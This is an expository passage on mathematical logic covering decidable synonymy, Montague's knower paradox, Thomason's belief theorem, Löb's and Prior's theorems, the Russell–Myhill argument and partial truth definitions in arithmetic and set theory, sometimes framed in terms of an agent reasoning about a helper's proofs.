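Suppose instead that two sentences mean the same if they have the same truth value in the standard model. If L had a formula Same(x, y) for this relation, then Same(x, ⌜0 = 0⌝) would define truth for L's sentences. By Tarski's theorem, no language that contains arithmetic and has an ordinary coding can define its own truth, so this relation is not even definable in L.

In addition-only arithmetic, by contrast, a program can check whether two sentences have the same truth value, because a decision procedure finds the truth value of each. The language can also define this relation under the even-odd coding, since two sentences have the same truth value exactly when the sum of their codes is even. A program can also tell whether two formulas φ(x) and ψ(x) of this language define the same set of numbers, because ∀x(φ(x) ↔ ψ(x)) is itself a sentence that the procedure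 decides.

### Languages in which equivalence is decidable

Logical equivalence becomes decidable if the language is simple enough. In propositional logic, letters such as p and q stand for whole statements, and sentences combine them with ¬, ∧, → and so on. For a chess-playing agent, let p be "White is checkmated" and q "White has lost". A truth table lists every combination of truth values:

| p | q | p → q | ¬q → ¬p | q → p |
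|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | true | false |
| false | false | true | true | true |

The third and fourth columns agree in every row, so p → q and ¬q → ¬p are equivalent. The last column differs from them in two rows, so q → p is not equivalent to either. In one of these rows, p is false and q is true, as in a game that White loses by resigning.

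With n letters the table has 2ⁿ rows, more than a billion for 30 letters. Programs can often avoid writing out every row, and a single row is enough to show that two sentences differ. But if some method could handle all pairs in polynomial time, then P would equal NP, and every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve.

A larger decidable language is first-order logic with only one-place predicates and no function symbols or equals sign. Leopold Löwenheim showed in 1915 that validity in this language is decidable. Suppose the only predicates are "x is white" and "x is attacked". Each object is then one of four kinds, depending on which predicates apply to it. The language can't express a difference between two objects of the same kind or how many objects of a kind there are, so the truth of a sentence depends only on which kinds have members. At least one kind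 must have members, which leaves 2⁴ − 1 = 15 cases.

To compare two sentences, a program evaluates both in all 15 cases. "No white piece is attacked" and "Every attacked piece is non-white" are true in exactly the same seven cases, where nothing is both white and attacked, so they are equivalent. The number of cases grows very quickly as predicates are added, and five predicates give more than four billion.

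The method fails once the language can relate objects to each other. László Kalmár proved in 1936 that a single two-place predicate, such as "x attacks y", is enough to make equivalence undecidable.

### Meaning as an algorithm

Logical equivalence is also a rather coarse notion of synonymy, because it gives all valid sentences the same meaning, including 0 = 0 and a sentence whose shortest proof fills a thousand pages. In 1892 Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's denotation, which for a sentence is its truth value, from its sense, which includes the way the expression presents what it denotes.

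Moschovakis (1994), in *Sense and denotation as algorithm and value*, points out that we understand "1 + 0 = 1" and "there exist infinitely many primes" differently, although both are true. Identifying meanings with sets of possible worlds would give both sentences the same meaning. His third example is that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2), which mathematicians understood although nobody knew, when he wrote, whether it was true.

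Frege never defined sense. In a 1906 letter to Edmund Husserl, he asked for "an objective criterion for recognizing a thought as the same thought" and suggested that logically equivalent sentences have the same sense. By Church's theorem, no program could apply that criterion in every case. Moschovakis considers the suggestion contrary to the spirit of Frege's theory.

Moschovakis proposes that the sense of a sentence is the algorithm that computes its truth value. For ∀x∃y x = y + y, the algorithm takes each number a and looks for a number b with a = b + b. It returns "false" if the search fails for some a, and "true" otherwise. No machine could finish checking infinitely many numbers, but he allows such idealised algorithms. In his view, anyone who understands the sentence already understands "for all" and "there is", and the algorithm may take them as given.

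In this theory, the algorithm that constitutes a sentence's meaning may be impossible to run. A decision procedure for synonymy must be possible to run, but it only has to compare the steps of two such algorithms, not carry them out.

### Comparing two senses

To make the steps explicit, one first rewrites a sentence in what Moschovakis (2006), in *A Logical Calculus of Meaning and Synonymy*, calls its canonical form. A program can compute this form. For 1 + 5 = 2 × 3, in a language with a separate symbol for each small number, it is

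a = b, where a := c + d, c := 1, d := 5, b := e × f, e := 2, f := 3.

The form's seven parts are the equation a = b and the six assignments. Two sentences are synonymous if their canonical forms have the same number of parts and one can match the parts so that matching parts always have the same value.

By this test, 1 + 5 = 2 × 3 is synonymous with 3 × 2 = 5 + 1, because the order of the two sides of an equation, a sum or a product makes no difference. The first equation is not synonymous with 1 + 5 = 6, which has five parts instead of seven, or with 2 + 4 = 2 × 3, which has seven parts but does not contain the number 5.

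Synonymous sentences don't have to be true. The slides *English as a programming language?* (Moschovakis, 2009) include the example of 2 + 3 = 6 and 3 + 2 = 6. Another synonymous pair is "Abelard loves Eloise" and "Eloise is loved by Abelard", which differ in grammar but require the same check. But "John loves himself" and "John loves John" differ in sense, because the second requires finding out twice who John is. The formula φ ∧ ψ is synonymous with ψ ∧ φ, but ¬¬φ is not synonymous with φ, because ¬¬φ involves two extra steps.

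The theory even distinguishes the senses of sentences that have no truth value. As an algorithm, the liar sentence is the instruction "carry out this instruction and reverse the result". The truth-teller ("this sentence is true") is "carry out this instruction and return the result". Neither instruction ever produces a value, but the two differ, so the sentences have different senses.

### Which synonymy relations are decidable

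Moschovakis proved in the 1994 paper that synonymy is decidable for any fixed interpretation with finitely many basic functions and relations. The theorem covers first-order logic and languages with self-referential definitions, such as those of the liar and the truth-teller. He later acknowledged a gap in the proof and filled it in *Detailed Proof of Theorem 4.1* (Moschovakis, 2007).

The procedure computes both canonical forms and tries every way of matching their parts. It then has to check whether matched parts always have the same value. There are infinitely many possible pairs, but Moschovakis shows that a finite "dictionary" of facts about the basic functions and relations is enough to decide every case. For arithmetic, the dictionary has to cover facts such as x + y = y + x.

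The theorem guarantees that a correct dictionary exists, but there is no general method for finding one. For each number m, we can define an interpretation over the natural numbers with two basic relations. P(x) always holds, and R(x) holds unless program m halts on input m within x steps. A program can check both relations for any given x. The sentences ∀x P(x) and ∀x R(x) are synonymous exactly if P and R are the same relation, which means that program m never halts on input m, so m is not in K. For any single m, one of two simple dictionaries gives the right answer. But a program that constructed the right dictionary from m would decide K, which no program can do.

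So a designer may have to supply the dictionary, and an agent with an incomplete one will misjudge some pairs. Moschovakis describes a man called Petros who says that he lives in Los Angeles but denies that he lives in LA. Petros can work out the structure of both sentences, but he lacks the dictionary entry that "Los Angeles" and "LA" name the same city.

Given the dictionary, a program can quickly check a proposed matching, but finding one may be harder. Kit Fine showed that, for languages with self-reference, deciding synonymy is at least as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same pattern of links. He turns a network into a sentence by giving each node a clause like the truth-teller and each link a clause of the form "this node or that node". Two networks have the same pattern exactly when their sentences are synonymous. Moschovakis calls the comparison relatively trivial for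 ordinary first-order sentences.

The 2006 paper extends the theory to a richer language where functions can take other functions as arguments. This seems necessary for English, since an adverb such as "rapidly" turns one verb meaning into another. Moschovakis conjectured that with a finite vocabulary, synonymy is decidable in this language too, and remarked that otherwise no person could, even in principle, know the language perfectly.

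By 2009 Moschovakis had proved that synonymy is decidable for finite vocabularies when the "adjusted level" of the terms, which limits how deeply functions of functions can be nested, is at most 2. This includes sentences built in simple ways from names, nouns, adjectives, verbs and adverbs. He listed the general problem as open. No program can decide whether two arbitrary terms in the same language have the same value, so a general proof of decidability would have to use the simple form of the parts.

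A stricter relation is synonymy under every interpretation of the vocabulary. "C. L. Dodgson" and "Lewis Carroll" are synonymous in our world, where they name the same man, but not under every interpretation. Hamm and Moschovakis (2010), in *A logic of meaning and synonymy*, state that this relation has a complete and decidable set of axioms. This doesn't conflict with Church's theorem, because their interpretations may change the meaning of every constant, including those for "and" and "every", while logical equivalence keeps the meaning of such words fixed.

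### From synonymy to a meaning predicate

Synonymy is undefinable in arithmetic if it means having the same truth value, undecidable but definable if it means logical equivalence, and decidable if it means expressing the same algorithm. Sameness of truth value is the coarsest of these relations, but neither of the other two is finer than the other. φ and ¬¬φ are logically equivalent but express different algorithms. 1 + 5 = 2 × 3 and 3 × 2 = 5 + 1 express the same algorithm but are not logically equivalent, because order could matter if + and × had other meanings. Decidability therefore depends on which sentences a relation distinguishes, not only on how fine the relation is. A program can also check whether two sentences mention the same things, although this relation doesn't even distinguish 0 = 0 from its negation.

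An agent can use synonymy without being able to refer to meanings. In Moschovakis's theory, senses are built from functions on the domain and are usually not members of it, so L's variables do not range over them. (Adding such fine-grained contents to the domain could also lead to contradictions like the one in the Russell–Myhill argument.) But since synonymy is decidable, arithmetic can define it as a relation between codes. Moschovakis uses this to express the principle that if Othello believes a sentence, such as "Cassio and Desdemona were lovers", he also believes every sentence synonymous with it, such as "Desdemona and Cassio were lovers". L can state this principle for all sentences at once if it has a predicate for what Othello believes.

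L can have a meaning predicate even if synonymy in L is undecidable. Let the content of a sentence be the smallest code of any sentence logically equivalent to it. Two sentences then have the same content exactly when they are logically equivalent, so synonymy is undecidable. But arithmetic can define equivalence, so it can also define Means(x, y) as "y is the smallest code of a sentence equivalent to the sentence with code x".

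Conversely, synonymy can be trivial to decide even when L has no meaning predicate. Let the content of the sentence with code n be 2n + 1 if the sentence is true and 2n if it is false. No two sentences have the same content, so a program can decide synonymy by checking whether two codes are equal. But L cannot define Means(x, y), because the formula Means(x, x + x + 0′) would then define truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

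A proof that synonymy is undecidable therefore does not show that L cannot express what its sentences mean. If each sentence has exactly one content and L's variables range over the contents, then L could use a meaning predicate to define synonymy as ∃z(Means(x, z) ∧ Means(y, z)). Under those conditions, a proof that L cannot define synonymy would show that L cannot express what its sentences mean.

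## Finding the weakest assumptions that still lead to contradiction

Tarski's theorem rules out a predicate that satisfies the whole T-schema, but an agent may need only weaker predicates. "The agent knows x" should hold only of truths, though not all of them, and "the agent believes x" can hold of falsehoods too. Richard Montague proved in 1963 that plausible conditions on knowledge already lead to a contradiction. Richmond Thomason obtained a similar result for belief in 1980.

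### Knowledge and Montague's theorem

Each instance of the T-schema combines two conditionals, True(⌜φ⌝) → φ and φ → True(⌜φ⌝). For knowledge, the first is right, because nobody can know a falsehood. The second would make the agent omniscient, so we replace it with a weaker rule about what the theory proves. Let T be a theory that contains Robinson arithmetic (Q), and let N(x) be a formula with two properties:

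- **Factivity:** T proves N(⌜φ⌝) → φ for every sentence φ.
- **Necessitation:** whenever T proves φ, T also proves N(⌜φ⌝).

Montague's theorem, in its simple form, is that T is then inconsistent.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence δ for which T proves δ ↔ ¬N(⌜δ⌝).
2. By factivity, T proves N(⌜δ⌝) → δ.
3. By lines 1 and 2, N(⌜δ⌝) implies its own negation, so T proves ¬N(⌜δ⌝).
4. By line 1, T therefore proves δ.
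5. By necessitation, T proves N(⌜δ⌝), which contradicts line 3.

In English, δ is "Nobody knows this sentence". If someone knew it, it would be true, and then nobody would know it. So nobody knows it, which makes it true. But we have just proved it, so we seem to know it after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) traces this "knower paradox" to a 1960 paper by David Kaplan and Montague.

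Any theory that proves the T-schema for a predicate also has factivity and necessitation for it, so the syntactic form of Tarski's theorem follows from Montague's. Neither condition alone leads to contradiction. The formula ¬x = x satisfies factivity because it is true of nothing, and x = x satisfies necessitation because it is true of everything. The proof uses each condition only once, for δ, so a restriction avoids the contradiction only if it excludes δ from one of them.

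The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doesn't need the general rule of necessitation. It assumes that the agent knows the theorems of arithmetic, every instance of factivity, and whatever follows from what it knows. Lines 1 to 4 use only arithmetic, factivity and logic, so the agent can follow them and come to know δ.

*A new modal liar* (Parent 2016) reports that Dean had called Montague's use of necessitation contentious. Line 5 applies the rule to a sentence whose proof depends on factivity, and one could forbid this. For example, let N(x) be provability in Peano arithmetic (PA), and let T be PA plus every sentence of the form "if PA proves φ, then φ". T is consistent because all its axioms are true, and it has factivity by construction. Necessitation holds for whatever PA alone proves but fails for sentences that T proves only with the new axioms, such as the consistency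 of PA.

*The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) also restricts the rule by where a sentence comes from, and obtains a fairly strong theory of knowledge that is consistent with arithmetic. In 1960, John Myhill had restricted the rule by a sentence's form, allowing only arithmetical sentences. The 2012 paper constructs a paradox that its own restriction blocks but Myhill's does not.

Jerzak (2017), in *Non-Classical Knowledge*, keeps the principles about knowledge and gives up classical logic. He builds a consistent theory in which knowledge is factive, we can know that it is factive, and we can extend our knowledge by simple logical steps.

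### Belief and Thomason's theorem

Beliefs can be false, so a belief predicate B(x) need not satisfy factivity. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, lists Thomason's four conditions on an ideal believer:

- **Introspection:** if the agent believes φ, it believes B(⌜φ⌝).
- **Self-trust:** for every sentence φ, the agent believes B(⌜φ⌝) → φ.
- **Logic:** the agent believes every valid sentence.
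- **Closure:** if the agent believes φ and φ → χ, it believes χ.

No human meets the last two, but they are more plausible for an idealised notion of belief. Roy Cook (Oxford University Press's blog, 2017) describes one under which people believe whatever their explicit beliefs commit them to.

Thomason's theorem is that an agent that meets these conditions and believes the axioms of Q believes every sentence.

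1. Q proves δ ↔ ¬B(⌜δ⌝) for some sentence δ. By logic and closure, the agent believes this equivalence.
2. By self-trust, the agent believes B(⌜δ⌝) → δ.
3. These two beliefs imply δ, as in Montague's proof, so the agent believes δ.
4. By introspection, it believes B(⌜δ⌝).
5. But δ and the equivalence imply ¬B(⌜δ⌝), so the agent believes that too.
6. A contradiction implies every sentence, so the agent believes every sentence.

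Self-trust requires only that the agent consider itself reliable, one sentence at a time, and this is enough to make its beliefs inconsistent. The conditions don't require any of its beliefs about the world to be true. *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* (2001) announces a similar result without assuming closure or any other idealisation, although a later notice corrects technical mistakes in several lemmas and one theorem.

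Perlis blames the assumption that an agent's beliefs are fixed. Suppose an agent with exactly two beliefs notices this and comes to believe "I have exactly two beliefs". It now has three, so the new belief is false. Similarly, an agent that adopts a belief about all its beliefs changes the set that the belief is about. Perlis therefore looks for principles that remain true as the agent adds beliefs.

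### Löb's theorem

Thomason's agent contradicts itself because it trusts itself about δ. For provability, such trust is limited even for ordinary sentences. By Löb's theorem, a theory such as Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it already proves φ.

Let Prov(y) be the formula ∃x PRF(x, y), which defines provability in PA. The proof uses three facts about it:

- **D1:** if PA proves φ, then PA proves Prov(⌜φ⌝).
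- **D2:** PA proves Prov(⌜φ → χ⌝) → (Prov(⌜φ⌝) → Prov(⌜χ⌝)).
- **D3:** PA proves Prov(⌜φ⌝) → Prov(⌜Prov(⌜φ⌝)⌝).

D1 is necessitation, D2 is closure, and D3 is a form of introspection that PA can prove about itself.

Löb's theorem states that if PA proves Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ, then PA proves φ. The proof resembles Curry's paradox, which concerns the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then the conditional holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if the sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists. This is what the sentence states, so it is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces truth with provability and "Santa Claus exists" with φ.

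1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence θ for which PA proves θ ↔ (Prov(⌜θ⌝) → φ).
2. Applying D1 to the left-to-right half of line 1, and then D2 twice, shows that PA proves Prov(⌜θ⌝) → (Prov(⌜Prov(⌜θ⌝)⌝) → Prov(⌜φ⌝)).
3. D3 supplies the middle condition, so PA proves Prov(⌜θ⌝) → Prov(⌜φ⌝).
4. By assumption, PA proves Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ, so it also proves Prov(⌜θ⌝) → φ.
5. This is the right-hand side of line 1, so PA proves θ.
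6. By D1, PA proves Prov(⌜θ⌝), and with line 4 it proves φ.

If φ is 0 = 0′, the assumption amounts to PA proving its own consistency. PA would then prove 0 = 0′, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows.

Provability has necessitation, so by Montague's theorem it cannot also have factivity if PA is consistent. Factivity for provability is the soundness schema, and by Löb's theorem PA proves the instance for a sentence φ exactly when it proves φ itself. The other instances are true but unprovable in PA. This limit is the Löbian obstacle for an agent that wants to rely on a helper's future proofs.

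Löb's theorem also has a form in the logic of provability, where □φ means "φ is provable". The usual logics of knowledge have the axiom □φ → φ. The logic GL instead has □(□φ → φ) → □φ, a version of Löb's theorem that PA can itself prove. Robert Solovay showed that the theorems of GL are exactly the general laws that PA can prove about its own provability. Saitou and Noguchi verified Solovay's theorem, Löb's theorem and the version of Löb's theorem used in GL in Lean.

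Löb's theorem depends on how one expresses provability. Rosser used the formula "there is a proof of φ, and no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code". If PA is consistent, this formula is true of exactly the provable sentences. As Saitou and Noguchi note, PA proves the consistency statement built from it. PA therefore proves "if 0 = 0′ is provable in Rosser's sense, then 0 = 0′" without proving 0 = 0′, so Löb's theorem fails for the formula. Montague's theorem still applies, because it needs neither D2 nor D3. Rosser's formula has necessitation, so PA cannot prove every instance of factivity for it.

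### Knowledge as an operator

The standard way to avoid Montague's contradiction is to treat "the agent knows that" as an operator rather than a predicate. An operator attaches to a sentence itself, as ¬ does, while a predicate applies to the sentence's name, as in "'Snow is white' is known". If φ is a formula, so is □φ, now read as "the agent knows that φ".

Factivity and necessitation are consistent for an operator. Suppose we add an operator □ to the language of PA, with every sentence □φ → φ as an axiom and a rule that lets us infer □φ from a proof of φ. If we delete every □ from a proof in this system, the factivity axioms become φ → φ and each use of necessitation just repeats a line, so the result is a proof in PA. Therefore, if the new system proved 0 = 0′, PA would too. The same argument works for the full schema □φ ↔ φ.

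The contradiction disappears because one can no longer construct δ. The diagonal lemma applies to formulas with a free variable, such as ¬N(x). Halbach (2020) points out in *Modal Predicates* that □x is as ungrammatical as ¬x, because x stands for an object, not a sentence. If we add a sentence d and the axiom d ↔ ¬□d by hand, Montague's proof works again. Perlis therefore argues that operators are no safer than predicates once the language can make and assert substitutions in its own sentences, an ability he considers essential for commonsense reasoning.

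Operators also make general statements harder to express. With a predicate, L can express "the helper knows something that the agent doesn't know" by starting with "there is an x". With operators, it can only express this for one sentence at a time. "Everything the agent knows is true" becomes an infinite list of sentences □φ → φ, and Halbach notes that one cannot deny such a list by negating a sentence. Halbach and Rossi (2024) observe in *Syntax, Truth, Paradox* that a predicate can replace an operator if the language has names for its sentences, but replacing a predicate with an operator requires extra devices.

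One such device is a variable that takes the place of a sentence. With quantifiers over such variables, the whole list becomes ∀p(□p → p). This looks like the statement that Rogers thought L could not express, and it uses no truth predicate. But an agent finds out what a helper has proved by examining proofs, which are strings with codes. To use the operator, the agent would need to connect □φ with some predicate N(⌜φ⌝) of codes. If the agent's theory proved □φ ↔ N(⌜φ⌝) for every sentence φ, N would have factivity and necessitation, so the theory would be inconsistent by Montague's theorem.

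### Prior's theorem

Quantifying over propositions also has a limit of its own, which doesn't involve codes. Arthur Prior discovered it in 1961, and Andrew Bacon examines it in a chapter of Nicolai and Stern's *Modes of Truth* (2021). Let "Said p" mean that Simon said at noon that p, and let σ be the sentence

∀p(Said p → ¬p),

or "nothing Simon said at noon is true". Prior's theorem is

Said σ → (∃p(Said p ∧ p) ∧ ∃p(Said p ∧ ¬p)).

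If Simon said at noon that nothing he said at noon is true, then he said both a truth and a falsehood at noon. Let σ be his statement that nothing he said at noon is true. If σ were true, it would apply to itself, since he said it at noon, and so it would be false. Therefore σ is false, and Simon said a falsehood. But if σ is false, something he said at noon is true, and since that can't be σ, he must have said at least two things.

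This is strange, because it seems that Simon could have said only that sentence at noon. The proof uses no facts about speech, so it also works for "believes", "hopes" and "fears". It requires only classical propositional logic and universal instantiation, the rule that A(φ) follows from ∀p A(p) for any sentence φ.

The theorem does not make the logic inconsistent, but it limits what a language can express about meaning. Let Means(x, p) be a relation between a code and a proposition, with p in sentence position. L then needs no separate relation Obtains, because it can express "x means something true" as ∃p(Means(x, p) ∧ p). By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence λ equivalent to

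¬∃p(Means(⌜λ⌝, p) ∧ p).

Let λ be a sentence equivalent to the claim that λ does not mean anything true, and suppose that λ means that λ. If λ were true, it would mean something true, and so it would be false. Therefore λ is false, and by the equivalence it does mean something true. Since λ is false, that true content must be a second one, in addition to the content that λ. So if L contains arithmetic and has universal instantiation, it cannot have a meaning relation on which each sentence φ means that φ and nothing else.

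### Replies to Prior

Prior accepted his theorem and concluded that Simon utters the words but says nothing with them. Bacon is sympathetic to accepting the theorem, but he points out that it also holds for "tried to say". If Simon utters "I'm not trying to say anything true", he either isn't trying to say that or is trying to say two things at once, and both are hard to believe.

The other replies restrict universal instantiation:

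- Bertrand Russell held that a proposition that quantifies over a domain cannot belong to that domain. This leads to a hierarchy of quantifiers, each covering only propositions built with quantifiers from lower levels. σ is then outside the range of its own quantifier.
- Bacon, John Hawthorne and Gabriel Uzquiano (2016) compared σ to the name "Pegasus". The Greeks told stories about Pegasus, but there is nothing that they told stories about. Similarly, Simon said that σ, but there is no proposition that he said. They constructed models in which Simon can say any proposition without saying anything else.
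- In the 2021 chapter, Bacon explores a view on which σ does exist. Someone can believe that Hesperus is bright without believing that Phosphorus is, although both are the planet Venus. Bacon concludes that we cannot always infer "there is something he believes to be bright" from "he believes that Hesperus is bright". He treats "Simon said that σ" in the same way and shows that the resulting theory is consistent.
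- *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* (2026) allows only variables, not whole formulas, to replace p. The paper uses this rule against Frederic Fitch's argument that if every truth can be known, every truth is known. The rule would also block Prior's proof, which replaces p with σ.

Each restriction limits what an agent can infer from ∀p(□p → p). The agent needs universal instantiation to infer φ from this sentence and □φ. With Russell's hierarchy, it can do so only for propositions on lower levels. If only variables may replace p, it cannot derive any particular instance □φ → φ from the general sentence. A designer could add instances for sentences without propositional quantifiers as separate axioms, but the agent would then rely less on the general sentence.

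### The Russell–Myhill argument

Prior's theorem holds however finely we distinguish propositions. The Russell–Myhill argument, which Russell gave in 1903 and Myhill rediscovered in 1958, is directed at theories that distinguish them very finely. *Skand theory and its applications* (2012) gives a short version. For each set m of propositions, let Πm be the proposition that every member of m is true. Suppose that different sets always give different propositions, as seems natural if the things a proposition is about are parts of it. Then there are at least as many propositions as sets of propositions. This contradicts Cantor's theorem, by which there are always more sets of propositions than propositions (three propositions, for example, form eight sets).

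To get an explicit contradiction, let R be the set of all propositions Πm that are not members of m. If ΠR is not in R, it meets the condition for being in R. If ΠR is in R, then it is Πm for some set m that does not contain it. Since different sets give different propositions, m is R, so ΠR is not in R.

One way to avoid the contradiction is to distinguish propositions less finely. If p is any proposition, the sets {p} and {p, 0 = 0} give equivalent propositions, because 0 = 0 is true anyway. If equivalent propositions are identical, two different sets can give the same proposition, and the argument fails. This happens when propositions are taken to be sets of possible worlds. But anyone who, like Moschovakis, wants equivalent sentences to be able to differ in meaning cannot use this reply.

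Another reply restricts which sets exist. The definition of R quantifies over all sets of propositions, including R itself. *Predicativity, the Russell-Myhill Paradox, and Church's Intensional Logic* (2015) formalizes the argument in Church's logic of meanings and considers a "predicative" restriction, which rules out such definitions. Without R, we can keep fine-grained propositions, but we lose some sets that ordinary reasoning about them would use.

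The argument does not rule out using parse trees as contents in arithmetic, even though they are very fine-grained. Arithmetic has no variables for sets of trees, so it can describe only the sets that some formula ψ(x) defines. It can still assign each such formula its own tree, such as the tree of the sentence ∀y(ψ(y) → y = y). The counterpart of R is the set of these trees that do not satisfy their own formula ψ. No formula defines this set, by the same argument that ruled out a satisfaction predicate, so no contradiction arises.

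## Checking the claim against fragments and stronger languages

Tarski's theorem concerns a formula True(x) that belongs to a language and applies to every sentence of that language. If we drop either condition, truth can become definable, even in classical logic. An agent's language L can define truth for some of its own sentences, and a larger language L′ can define truth for every sentence of L.

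### Truth for sentences without quantifiers

The simplest sentences of arithmetic have no quantifiers, for example

¬(0′ + 0′ = 0′ ∧ 0 = 0).

To evaluate this sentence, start with its equations. The first is false and the second is true, so the conjunction is false and the whole sentence is true. Since one number can code a finite list, arithmetic can describe this procedure. Let True₀(x) state that there is a list that marks each part of the sentence with code x as 1 or 0, such that

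- an equation gets 1 exactly if its two sides have the same value,
- a negation gets 1 exactly if the negated part gets 0,
- a conjunction gets 1 exactly if both its parts do, and
- the whole sentence gets 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) includes truth for quantifier-free sentences among the truth predicates that arithmetic can define.

True₀(x) begins with "there is a list", so it has a quantifier and lies outside the class of sentences whose truth it defines. No quantifier-free formula could replace it. Each equation in a quantifier-free formula with one free variable x compares two polynomials in x, so the equation holds either for every x or for only finitely many. The whole formula is therefore true of finitely many numbers or of all but finitely many. But infinitely many numbers code true quantifier-free sentences, and infinitely many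 do not.

The liar sentence for True₀ causes no contradiction, because it contains quantifiers and True₀ satisfies the T-schema only for sentences without them.

### Adding quantifiers level by level

A longer list of the same kind can evaluate a sentence whose quantifiers are all bounded. A Σ₁ sentence ∃y φ(y) is true if there are a number k and a list showing that φ(k) is true. For ∃y y × y = 0′′′′, k can be 2. This condition is itself Σ₁, so an agent with only Σ₁ formulas can define truth for its own sentences. Denying that a Σ₁ sentence is true means ruling out every k and every list, which takes a Π₁ formula.

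At the next level, a Σ₂ sentence ∃y φ(y) is true if, for some k, the negation of φ(k) is not true. That negation is equivalent to a Σ₁ sentence, so the truth formula for Σ₁ sentences applies to it. Repeating this step gives a truth formula for each level.

For each n, arithmetic can define truth for all sentences with at most n alternations between "there is" and "for all". The negation of any such sentence is equivalent to a sentence in the same class, so by Tarski's argument no formula with at most n alternations can define truth for the class, but a formula with n + 1 alternations can.

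One can also count depth instead of alternations, with each connective or quantifier adding one step. *Tarskian Truth Theories over Set Theory* and *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate* (2017) both use truth formulas based on depth. The formula for depth k + 1 holds of x when x is ¬φ and φ is not true at depth k, or when x is φ ∨ χ and at least one of φ and χ is true at depth k, and so on. Each formula contains copies of the previous one, so continuing through all depths would produce an infinitely long formula, which L does not have.

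### An agent that uses only simple formulas

These truth formulas help an agent that builds a helper. Suppose the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), and every line of the helper's proofs is a formula with at most n alternations. According to *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), PA proves the T-schema for each level, and also proves that the level's truth formula respects the rules of logic and that PA's own axioms at that level are true. The agent can then prove the single sentence "everything this helper proves is true" by induction on the number of lines in a proof.

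Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the helper cannot produce every PA proof. PA proves one such sentence for each n. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove the generalisation over all n, because that generalisation would imply PA's consistency.

The agent's argument uses a truth formula with more than n alternations, so an agent under the same limit as its helper could not make this argument. Each helper that relies on a further helper in the same way must impose a lower limit on it, so the chain ends after finitely many steps.

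Limiting the complexity of an agent's axioms also leaves some truths unprovable. Suppose an agent could use as axioms all true sentences with at most n quantifier alternations, although no program can list them. If these axioms implied every truth of arithmetic, then "x follows from true sentences with at most n quantifier alternations" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Enayat and Visser extend this argument beyond true arithmetic in *Incompleteness of boundedly axiomatizable theories* (2023), using a provability formula like Rosser's.

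### Levy's truth formulas for set theory

The standard set theory ZF has a similar hierarchy, in which a quantifier is bounded if it ranges only over the members of some set. Azriel Levy's truth formula for sentences with only bounded quantifiers relies on transitive sets, which contain all members of their members. Let φ be such a sentence, and let m be a transitive set that contains every set named in φ. The quantifiers in φ then range only over members of m, so φ is true exactly if it is true within m. ZF can define truth within a set, so both "φ is true in some such m" and "φ is true in every such m" define truth for these sentences.

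The higher levels work as they do in arithmetic. For each n ≥ 1, a Σₙ formula defines truth for the Σₙ sentences of set theory, and every sentence of set theory is equivalent to a Σₙ sentence for some n. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Levy avoids Tarski's paradox because the negation of a Σₙ formula is generally not Σₙ.

### A larger language

To cover all sentences of arithmetic at once, one can add a new symbol True to L. Call the resulting language L′. Tarski's clauses for it are:

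- **Equations:** True(⌜s = t⌝) holds exactly if the terms s and t have the same value.
- **Not:** True(⌜¬φ⌝) ↔ ¬True(⌜φ⌝).
- **And:** True(⌜φ ∧ χ⌝) ↔ (True(⌜φ⌝) ∧ True(⌜χ⌝)).
- **For all:** True(⌜∀x φ(x)⌝) holds exactly if True(⌜φ(n)⌝) holds for every number n.

Each clause is one sentence of L′ that quantifies over the codes of all sentences of L. The sentence ∀x ¬(x = 0 ∧ x = 0′) means that no number is both 0 and 1.

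1. By the clause for "for all", it is true exactly if ¬(n = 0 ∧ n = 0′) is true for every n.
2. By the clause for "not", this holds exactly if n = 0 ∧ n = 0′ is not true for any n.
3. By the clause for "and", this holds exactly if there is no n for which n = 0 and n = 0′ are both true.
4. By the clause for equations, this holds exactly if no number equals both 0 and 1.

No number does, so the sentence is true. Line 4 has the same content as the original sentence, so the steps also prove that sentence's instance of the T-schema. The clauses yield every other instance for L in the same way.

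The converse fails because, as Tarski observed, the T-schema does not prove "for every sentence, either it or its negation is true". A proof can use only finitely many instances of the schema, and these leave open how True applies to all other sentences.

L′ cannot define truth for all of its own sentences either, by Tarski's theorem. One can add a second truth predicate for the sentences of L′, then a third for the resulting language, and so on, which produces Tarski's hierarchy of languages. *Tightness and solidity in fragments of Peano Arithmetic* (2025) studies theories with m truth predicates stacked in this way. One of its proofs compares two candidate truth predicates for the same level and shows that they agree by induction on the depth of sentences.

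### Defining arithmetical truth in set theory

Set theory can define arithmetical truth without a new symbol. Exactly one set of arithmetical sentences satisfies the four clauses, so φ is true if and only if some set satisfies the clauses and contains φ. This definition can't be stated in arithmetic, because arithmetical variables range only over numbers, and a number can code a finite list but not the infinite set of all truths.

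Enayat shows that the method works for any structure whose domain is a set, and that theories much weaker than ZF are enough to carry it out. An agent that reasons in ZF can therefore state and prove that every theorem of PA is true. But the universe of all sets is not a set, so the agent cannot use this method to define truth for the language of ZF.

A theory that can define truth may still be unable to prove soundness. *The Mostowski Bridge* (Enayat, 2025) discusses Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB), which adds variables for classes, collections that may be too large to be sets. GB proves no sentence in the language of ZF that ZF does not already prove. So if ZF is consistent, GB cannot prove that it is, by Gödel's second theorem.

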